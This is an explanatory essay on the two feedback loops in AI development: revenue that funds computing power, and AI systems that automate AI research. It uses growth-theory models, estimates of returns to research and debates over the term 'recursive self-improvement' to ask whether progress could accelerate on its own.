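# Two feedback loops in AI development: revenue that pays for computing power, and AI that improves AI research

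## The two feedback loops and the terms needed to compare them

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) leads to further progress through two feedback loops. In the economic loop, companies sell AI systems, and the revenue, along with the investment it attracts, pays for the computing power behind better systems. In the research loop, AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors. Both loops were operating in 2026, but it is much less clear how strong they are, or whether the research loop could one day keep speeding up AI progress with no extra people, money or chips from outside.

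A feedback loop exists when the output of a process later becomes an input to the same process. Many processes meet this definition. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that better computer chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design the next chips. The existence of a loop therefore matters less than how much of each improvement feeds back into the process and how long that takes.

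### The economic loop

Suppose a company has trained a more capable model, the program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. The company puts the model into a chat subscription or a coding tool, or charges other firms to use it. If the product does more useful work, more people pay for it. Investors who expect this to continue also provide capital, so the company can spend before the revenue arrives. It buys or rents chips and data centers, and pays for the electricity to run them. With more computing power ("compute"), it can run more experiments and a larger training run, which together produce a more capable model.

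Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, describes the company's business as this kind of loop in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She calls it a "flywheel" of compute, research, products and revenue, and reports that OpenAI's compute and revenue each roughly tripled every year from 2023 to 2025. The loop would produce this matching growth, but the match is weak evidence of how strong the loop is because causation runs both ways. More compute lets a company serve more customers, and the revenue from them can pay for more compute.

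80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that a company with twice the compute can run twice as many copies of its model for customers and also train a better model, so that each copy earns more. On that reasoning, revenue could more than double. The loop's weak point is demand. If extra compute stops yielding better models, or customers run out of work worth paying for, the next chip earns less than it costs and the loop stalls.

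The economic loop also has slow steps. Friar writes that a company must commit to compute years in advance and sometimes ends up with more capacity than its customers use, or less than they need. AI might shorten these delays by helping to design and manufacture chips, which would add another feedback loop through hardware.

### The research loop

In this loop, the company's own staff use the more capable model. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Claude now does much of the engineering. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines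 and little else, and in about two hours Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days. Claude can also run experiments that someone else has specified. People still make most of the decisions about which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

This work produces improvements such as a training procedure that needs fewer calculations, code that runs faster on existing chips, or better data and practice tasks for the model to learn from. The company uses these improvements to build its next model, which does more of the research, does it better, or costs so little to run that the company can afford many more copies. Chan and colleagues describe the result as a growing research workforce, in which AI enlarges the workforce and the larger workforce makes better AI. Other authors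 call the research loop the core feedback loop or the software feedback loop.

The research loop can turn much faster than the economic loop. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost as soon as the model exists, whereas new hardware requires manufacturing and construction. Making the model also takes time, however, and a training run can last three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round a loop its generation time. Generation time varies a good deal even within the research loop. Changing the software that surrounds a model, such as its tools and working memory, takes much less time than redesigning the main training process.

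### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Companies use compute in three ways. Training compute produces the models they release. Experimental compute is used for trial runs and tests that do not directly produce a released model. Inference compute runs finished models for paying customers or the company's own researchers. The research loop therefore needs hardware too, because an AI system that writes and tests code uses inference compute, and the trial runs it starts use experimental compute.

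Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of capability requires, and it rises as methods improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 better methods had cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and it puts what the two loops produce on one scale. A company with 100 units of training compute and a present efficiency defined as 1 has an effective compute of 100. If it doubles its chips, its effective compute becomes 200 × 1 = 200. If it instead finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, its efficiency becomes 2 and its effective compute is 100 × 2 = 200. Either way, it should be able to train the same model. If it does both,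 its effective compute is 200 × 2 = 400.

Extra chips and better training methods are equivalent only for training. Extra chips can also run experiments or handle customer requests, while a better training method may not reduce the cost of serving customers. But a method, once found, works on every chip the company owns. A single efficiency figure is also a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates in which better methods have yielded larger gains in large training runs than in small ones.

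### Why feedback need not accelerate

Economists compare links as different as sales and experiments using elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If a model that is 1% more capable brings in 1.5% more revenue, the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability is 1.5.

Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose, using invented numbers for the economic loop, that a 1% better model brings 1.5% more revenue, 1% more revenue lets the company add compute 1% faster, and 1% more compute makes the next model 0.4% better. The loop's strength is then 1.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.6. One weak link lowers the total even when the others are strong.

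The research loop is the easiest place to see how a loop's strength affects growth. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is 100 and rising by 10 points a year, or 10%. Some years later it has reached 200, and the company has the same human staff and the same chips. Better AI now does more of the research, but the easy discoveries are gone. How fast is efficiency rising now?

| Yearly rise at a level of 200 | Growth rate | What happens to growth |
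|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 7.5% | It fades |
| 20 points | 10% | It stays exponential |
| 30 points | 15% | It speeds up |

All three rows involve feedback. Even in the first, AI may help the researchers a lot, and efficiency rises by more points a year than it used to, but its growth rate falls. Only the last row shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in inputs from outside the loop. The condition about outside inputs matters because real companies keep hiring people and buying chips, so their fast progress might come largely from feedback or hardly at all.

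Two forces pull growth towards the first row. One is diminishing returns, which means that each further improvement needs more research effort than the last. 80,000 Hours proposes testing whether doubling the research effort that goes into AI algorithms, with the number of chips unchanged, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and their work produces the next doubling. Otherwise, each round adds proportionally less than the one before.

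The other force is a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits progress even when the other inputs are plentiful. If a project spends half its time on coding and half waiting for experiments to finish, AI that codes instantly would only double the project's speed. The strength of a loop can therefore change as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress.

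### Good's argument and the step it skips

The idea of runaway progress in AI research goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His guess that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up fairly well.

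Ord points out that the argument depends on repetition, with one system building a better one, which builds a better one again. But repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor 110, the next 115, and the next 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none ever reaches 120.

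Good's 1965 argument does not address whether a more capable designer achieves an improvement at least as large, in proportion, as the one before. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 called this missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In 2013 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to Good's paragraph and asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much new thinking power comes from putting existing thinking power into better computers and algorithms. Good's conclusion may be right, but that is an empirical question his argument does not settle.

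Chan and colleagues, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities, list what could stop the process: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. They think AI could overcome all of these, but they call the evidence for this preliminary and mixed.

The term "intelligence explosion" has come to mean different things. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capability goes to infinity in finite time, which is a property of equations. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. A model that produces infinite capability can still describe a period of very fast growth, until a factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

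### The dispute over "recursive self-improvement"

The use of AI to help make better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Yudkowsky popularised the term in the 2000s, and writers now use it in at least three senses. Two researchers at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, describe who uses which sense in a note the group published. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. The researcher Nathan Lambert applies it only if the feedback is strong enough for super-exponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic apply it only if the process is fully autonomous.

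These definitions differ so much that people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) is happening. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and described this as RSI. A month later, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and wrote "We are not there yet". Clark, one of the company's founders, has since distinguished this autonomous, "maximalist" version of RSI from a "prosaic" version in which the laboratories' productivity compounds.

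Lambert's definition of RSI, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, is the strictest about growth. The loop must be closed, each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and no friction may build up. Lambert expects friction to build up, and so proposes the term "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to AI development but progress looks closer to a straight line than to an exponential. Ord uses the term RSI more broadly, for everything from slight assistance to full automation, including cases where the gains soon taper off. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observes that even the "self" is open to question. Ord's usage covers both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system.

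None of these definitions is wrong, but they are of little help in predicting what happens next. Cunningham and colleagues remark that if any feedback counts, almost every technology since the dawn of humanity qualifies. Full autonomy is a clear milestone and matters for human control, but it does not determine how fast AI improves. Progress could still run into diminishing returns in a fully automated laboratory, or speed up for years in one where people set the direction. A definition that requires super-exponential growth makes the label depend on whether such growth will happen, which is what is in dispute. It is more useful to ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is getting stronger. These questions also apply to the economic loop, which the term "self-improvement" never described well, and both can be answered with numbers, at least in principle.

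### Where the loops touch

Both loops have the same main product, AI models. A model that a company sells to programmers can also write code for the company's own researchers, who often get it first. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher had roughly quadrupled between July and late August, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

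A gain in one loop can therefore strengthen the other. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol helped optimise the software that serves its customers, which cut the cost of serving them by 20%. If the whole saving came from using less chip time, the same chips could handle a quarter more work. OpenAI could sell the extra capacity, lower its prices, or give the freed chips to its researchers.

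The two loops compete for computing power because a company cannot use the same chip for research and for serving customers at the same time. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and believes that OpenAI would have won customers faster if it had had more. If a company sells all its chip time, it has none left for the research behind its next model, but if it reserves too much for research, it gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips. According to Interconnects, people will continue to make these choices and argue over them however good the models become.

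The shared model may also help one loop more than the other. The research loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, while the economic loop needs AI that is good at whatever customers will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" and "broad" capabilities, though they admit the line between them is less clear in practice. A model might become far better at making code run faster, where a quick test can confirm each gain, but hardly any better at most office work. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while revenue did not, and the company would have to fund more experimental compute some other way.

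## Growth theory of the research loop

Long before AI could write code, economists were asking when progress feeds on itself. They usually use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how a whole economy produces new ideas. Growth theorists apply this equation to AI, holding compute and human staff fixed, to find out when the research loop would produce self-sustaining acceleration.

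### The Jones law

Jones's law gives the growth rate of a technology. AI researchers usually write it like this:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of the technology, here algorithmic efficiency. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 32%, because they duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as the easy discoveries run out. If β is 0.7, the same researchers improve the technology 38% more slowly, in percentage terms, after A doubles.

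With a constant number of researchers, the technology's growth rate falls toward zero for any β above zero. If the number of researchers grows steadily, the technology's growth rate eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. If r is 1.4, research effort that grows by 10% a year supports technology that improves by about 14% a year.

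### Full automation on a fixed stock of chips

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, sets out the simplest version of the research loop in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* In its example, AI does all the research, and total effort E is the number of chips multiplied by the software's efficiency A. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles E. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

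Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 4 months, a little over twice the average pace since 2019 implied by the 700-fold saving on GPT-2. How long each later doubling takes then depends on β.

| | β = 0.7 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.81 times | 1.23 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 19 days | 26 months |
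| Time for ten doublings | 19 months | 10 years |

In the left-hand column, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite total of 4 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 21 months. At that point the equation gives infinite efficiency. In the right-hand column, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Even a loop that is slowing down in this way can produce a great deal of progress, since ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

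The two cases also look similar at the start. The second doubling takes 3.2 months in one and 4.9 months in the other, a difference that noise in measurements of real algorithmic efficiency could easily hide.

Ord points out that this models a labour explosion, in which the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. A company could also use its researchers to make the models more intelligent, so Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound on what full automation could do.

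### When people still do part of the work

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which does not require AI to do all the research. It asks how much the flow of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency is 1% higher, with human staff and compute unchanged. If the answer is more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. Two effects contribute to the total:

self-feedback of ideas + (effect of capability on improvements × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

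The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. Past discoveries can help by providing tools and insights, or hurt because the easy ones were made first and the remaining ones are harder. In Jones's law this term equals 1 − β. The product in brackets is the strength of the research loop.

The worked example fits this condition. With β at 0.7, the self-feedback is 0.3 and full automation adds 1, so the total is 1.3 and growth is explosive. With β at 1.3, the self-feedback is −0.3, so the total is 0.7 and growth fades. If β is 0.7 but people still do so much of the research that the loop adds only 0.4, the total is again 0.7 and growth fades, even though β is the same as in the first case.

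Put another way, the condition is that r times the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% gain in efficiency exceeds 1. Under full automation that increase is 1%, so r only has to be above 1. If the increase is 0.5%, r has to be above 2. Forecasters therefore need evidence about how much of the research AI does, as well as evidence about r from the history of software. From a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's loop is below the threshold but strengthening.

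### What past software research suggests about returns

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI made the most careful estimates of r in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data were for Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have continually improved. Its developers publish how much playing strength each version gains. The researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. They estimated r at about 0.83, just under the threshold of 1, but the standard error of 0.15 is too large to rule out a value above 1.

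They had far less evidence for four other kinds of software: computer vision programs, which interpret images; reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error; SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once; and linear programming, a standard way of solving planning problems.

| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
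| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges for the last four fields are 90% intervals. All four central estimates are above 1, which would support an explosion, but each rests on a single number for progress, an average rate over several years, set against a count of people who published papers on the subject. One data point is not enough to check whether Jones's law fits a field. SAT solvers are the only field whose whole range lies above 1. Erdil and colleagues derived the progress figure for that field by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

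In chess, progress may drive effort as well as result from it, because developers may run more tests when the program seems ripe for improvement. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two effects but did not find one. It is also unclear what counts as effort. They could have counted only the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrower count can grow much faster.

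The chess result also shows that r alone does not determine how fast a loop would speed up or fade. The best-fitting exponents for Stockfish were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. If those numbers applied to fully automated AI research, each doubling would take only 6% longer than the last, and the tenth would take about 1.7 times as long as the first. For years, this growth would be almost indistinguishable from steady exponential growth.

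Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident that the loop would accelerate. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), they compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers improving it has grown. They conclude that software has probably improved faster, which implies an r above 1. They also expect a large jump before any acceleration begins, because soon after full automation a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones.

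This adds less independent evidence than it seems to. Davidson and Thomas Houlden say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that both their report and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on the Epoch AI estimates. Comparing growth rates is also a risky shortcut, because it gives the right answer only if both rates have been steady for some time. For Stockfish, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which suggests an r of 2.4, almost three times the figure Erdil and colleagues got from the full history.

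By contrast, r seems to be only about 0.25 to 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. Software research may well have unusually high returns, but the evidence is compatible with r being above or below 1. Epoch AI similarly calls a software-only explosion possible but not strongly supported.

### Research also needs experiments

Measuring research input by the number of researchers leaves out the computers they use. Hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, and Epoch AI suggests that better hardware may have let researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, some of the progress credited to researchers came from better hardware, and software progress would slow if the hardware stayed the same.

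Suppose experimental compute has a weight of two-thirds in research effort and researchers have a weight of one-third. Doubling the researchers without adding chips then raises effort by only 26%, and r would have to exceed 3 for the loop to accelerate. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use a weight of about two-thirds for compute in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Statistical studies have so far been inconclusive on how far researchers can make up for missing compute. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question with tests, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

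Forethought replies that AI researchers might be able to run more and more experiments on the same number of chips, because better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. This is plausible for some experiments, but it helps less if a method has to be tested at full scale before anyone can trust it.

Better methods may also need larger training runs to improve models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises capability only if there is enough training compute to use it. Once compute becomes the limit, an AI research workforce could keep discovering excellent algorithms without improving its models. They add, however, that companies may have found methods suited to large training runs because their compute was growing. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute would have good reason to look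 for methods that work well on small runs.

### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's law allows for crowding, but it assumes that every doubling of researchers speeds progress up by the same proportion. With λ at 0.4, that is 32%, whether the company goes from ten researchers to twenty or from ten billion to twenty billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right for very large numbers. For example, however many of today's engineers work on a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

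Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, sees two reasons why AI research has the same problem. First, experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments side by side but do not shorten any one of them. Second, researchers have to coordinate to avoid duplicate work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AI systems doing the research should be good at some of this, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their experiment logs instantly. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

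Better tools can raise the limit. Accurate simulators let engineers test many designs at once, and software for managing teams of AI agents lets one project use more of them. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. The outcome depends on how fast they improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

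In Trammell's model, a historical estimate of r below 1 still implies that the loop does not explode. An estimate above 1 no longer shows that it will, because the history of human research contains nothing like a workforce that doubles every few months. Trammell proposes testing when extra AI agents stop helping by giving larger and larger groups of them the same research problem for the same length of time. The objection applies only to gains from having more researchers. AI systems that got better at choosing which experiments to run would speed up research without any more of them working at once.

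### The time it takes to go round the loop

Jones's law also assumes that research speeds up as soon as efficiency rises, with no delay for testing or training. Ord replaces this smooth curve with separate steps, each lasting one generation time, and works out what it would take to reach infinity by a fixed date.

The size of the improvements has very little effect on whether capability can become infinite in a finite time. If every trip round the loop takes at least three months, a company can complete at most four a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, even if capability squares itself every time. Infinite growth requires the generation time to fall quickly towards zero. Trips that take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all fit into two years, so adding the same small improvement on every trip is enough to reach infinity. If the trips take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3,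 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so capability is still finite at any given date, however large the improvements are.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a fast loop in 1985. In his scenario, AI systems that do research double the speed of computer chips in two years. They then run on the faster chips, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years in total. Ord thinks real generation times are highly unlikely to keep falling like this. Changes to the software around a model are the quickest to make, but they would probably soon stop yielding gains if the model itself stayed the same. A successor to today's most advanced chipmaking equipment could take decades to develop.

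The same limit changes the worked example. With β at 0.7, the third doubling of efficiency would take 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run. If no doubling can take less than three months, ten doublings take about 31 months instead of 19, and efficiency no longer becomes infinite at 21 months. It still rises a thousandfold in under three years.

The absence of a mathematical singularity is not very reassuring, because growth can be super-exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, as Ord shows. In Jones's law with full automation, super-exponential growth always reaches infinity in finite time, but only because of the way the equation is written. If an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow super-exponentially but always remain finite.

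Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential before levelling off at a ceiling. Someone who measured the loop during the second phase would find it strengthening and might forecast infinite growth. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached.

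Whether AI progress counts as super-exponential can also depend on the scale used, which is a good reason to distrust any single chart of it. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### A reproduction number for AI research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a number for AI research similar to the one epidemiologists use for outbreaks, which spread when each patient infects more than one other person on average. The number is χ × a ÷ σ, where a is the boost that better AI could give to later research, χ (chi) is the share of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round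 if the number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1.

Burtsev's reproduction number equals r if AI does all the research and nothing is lost along the way. The boost corresponds to λ and the growing difficulty to β, which gives 1.43 and 0.77 for the two cases in the worked example. Burtsev's main contribution is to separate how fast AI is improving from whether its improvement feeds on itself. More money, staff or chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory can therefore advance quickly while its reproduction number is below 1, or cross that threshold without its results looking unusual.

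In Burtsev's model, a small lead can grow by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number in each trip round the loop, so the delay also limits how fast the lead grows. If that number is 1.5 and a trip takes six months, the lead grows at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much research the company does in that time.

Laboratories also learn from one another, and this can push a whole industry over the threshold when no single company has crossed it. Suppose two similar laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined number is 1.1. Testing one company's loop in isolation would not detect this effect.

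Even after the number rises above the threshold of 1, it falls back below as a research approach nears its limits and progress gets harder. It may rise again if a new approach opens up more room for progress. Burtsev simulates this with invented values for the strength of the loop. The simulation assumes that, without feedback, superintelligence arrives 72 years after human-level AI. Weak feedback that never exceeds the threshold cuts this interval to 53 years, and the strongest setting cuts it to less than six months. These numbers are not forecasts, since nobody has measured the quantities behind them, but their wide range shows why measuring the loop's strength matters.

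### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

So far this section has treated efficiency as a single number, but a training process has many parts, and AI will be better at improving some than others. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. The first time AI halves the compute that part needs, the total falls from 100 units to 75, and overall efficiency rises by a third. The next halving raises efficiency by 20%, and the one after that by 11%. The total can never fall below 50 units, however much AI improves the second part.

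This is one mechanism behind the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. The loop may be strong enough to accelerate while the improvable part is a large share of the cost, but it weakens as that share shrinks. Some parts also have little room to improve. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI will help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with the basic design of models, where a proper test can be expensive. A burst of progress on tasks that are cheap to check would then be weak evidence that the whole loop was accelerating.

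The same unevenness could confine the acceleration to narrow capabilities, since Cunningham and colleagues' condition covers only capabilities that help improve algorithms. Whether broader abilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and on whether that gain is shrinking. Suppose the total in the condition is 1.3, so algorithmic efficiency is accelerating. If the benefit to broader abilities falls by 0.4% for every 1% rise in efficiency, their total is 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, and their growth slows even though algorithmic efficiency is accelerating.

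This could happen if broad abilities depend on data that better algorithms cannot replace. Ord makes a related point about tasks with no clear way to score an answer. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose solutions a computer can check, and it is unclear whether even unlimited compute would make the same approach work on these other tasks.

Even a narrow acceleration could transform large parts of science and the software industry, because mathematics and most programming are also easy to check. The acceleration might also spread to other areas. Cunningham and colleagues note that a system built only to do well on research benchmarks could discover, for example, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. This would help with the tasks for which good data is scarce.

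## Growth theory of the economic loop and of both loops together

The calculations so far have held the number of chips fixed, but in the economic loop, revenue buys more chips. Economists have a much older theory for this loop, since every business that reinvests its earnings in machines runs a similar one.

### Machines that pay for more machines

Take an economy with 100 machines, a fixed number of human workers and a yearly output of 40. Each year it invests a fifth of its output, which buys 8 new machines, and 5 old ones wear out, so the stock of machines grows by 3%. What happens once the stock doubles to 200 depends on who does the work.

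| With 200 machines | Output | New machines a year | Machines wearing out | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people work alongside them | 52.8 | 10.6 | 10 | 0.3% |
| Machines do all the work | 80 | 16 | 10 | 3% |
| Machines do all the work, and technology is 10% better | 88 | 17.6 | 10 | 3.8% |

In the first row, the elasticity of output with respect to machines is 0.4, close to the share of income that goes to owners of capital in American business. Doubling the machines raises output by only 32%, because there are fewer people to work with each machine. But twice as many machines wear out, so growth nearly stops. This is the textbook reason why investment alone cannot keep an economy growing.

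An economy today can reinvest its output in factories and tools but, as 80,000 Hours points out, not in more workers. If AI and robots could do every job, the economy could build workers too. Doubling both workers and tools would about double output, so growth would continue at 3%, as in the second row. If the machines also did research, each doubling of workers and tools would more than double output, and growth would speed up.

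Human labour once behaved like the third row. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough figures for world population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, 140 years to double from 800 million and 60 years to double from 1.6 billion. More food supported more people, who found better ways to grow food. Then population stopped keeping pace with output, and economic growth has been fairly steady over the past century. Machines that can replace workers would let labour grow with output again.

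The effect could be large even without faster research. 80,000 Hours cites work by Epoch AI in which adding general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each to a standard growth model makes total output grow by 30% a year. Nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the assumption that a robot this cheap can do whatever a person can.

Partial automation also raises growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a simple model in which better technology raises output, the extra output buys machines, and the machines raise output again. If machines do 40% of the work, technology that improves by 1% a year eventually makes output per worker grow by 1% ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7% a year. If machines do 70%, output per worker grows by about 3.3% a year.

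That formula no longer holds when machines do all the work. Aghion and colleagues find that fully automating goods production, while technology keeps improving steadily for reasons outside the model, makes the growth rate rise without limit, though output stays finite at every date. Fully automating research as well makes output infinite in finite time.

### One condition for both loops

Cunningham and colleagues extend their fixed-compute condition so that chips and data can grow too. Progress in algorithmic efficiency then sustains its own acceleration if three terms add up to more than 1:

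research loop + economic loop through training compute and data + economic loop through research compute > 1

The research loop's term is its strength in the fixed-compute condition, divided by the exponent β from Jones's law.

The second term needs no new algorithms, because revenue pays directly for larger training runs and more data. Its strength is how much output responds to capability, multiplied by how much capability responds to training compute and data.

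The third term covers money that buys researchers more experimental and inference compute. They use it to find better methods, which raise capability and therefore earnings. The term is the product of the response of output to capability, the response of capability to efficiency, and the response of research to its compute, again divided by β.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine. A 1% rise in either efficiency or training compute raises capability by 1%. The research loop is 0.6, and 1% more research compute raises the flow of improvements by 0.4%. Past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones directly, so β is 1, and extra data has no effect. The table uses two values for the remaining term, the response of output to capability.

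| | Output response of 0.2 | Output response of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Research loop | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Economic loop through training compute | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 |
| Economic loop through research compute | 0.20 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.40 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Total | 0.88 | 1.16 |

In the right-hand column, progress accelerates even though the research loop reaches only 0.6 and the two economic terms together reach only 0.56. Each loop is too weak to sustain acceleration alone, so someone who studied only one would miss the acceleration they produce together. The total passes 1 when the output response is about 0.29.

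The growth in the two columns would be hard to tell apart as it happened. With these numbers and no delays, each doubling of capability eventually takes 3.5% longer than the one before in the left-hand column and 4.5% less time in the right-hand column. Delays would make the difference even harder to see, because the part of the feedback that raises the total above 1 has to pass through sales, chip orders and construction.

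The condition rests on the convenient assumption that if output is 1% higher, companies add compute and data 1% faster. This is reasonable for one company that buys a small share of the world's chips, but less so for a whole industry, because its purchases bid up chip prices.

Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence on the size of the output response, and what they cite points to a small effect so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Even a precise estimate of the output response would mean little without the other elasticities, because capability has no natural unit. Changing the scale used to measure capability changes each elasticity but does not change their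 products.

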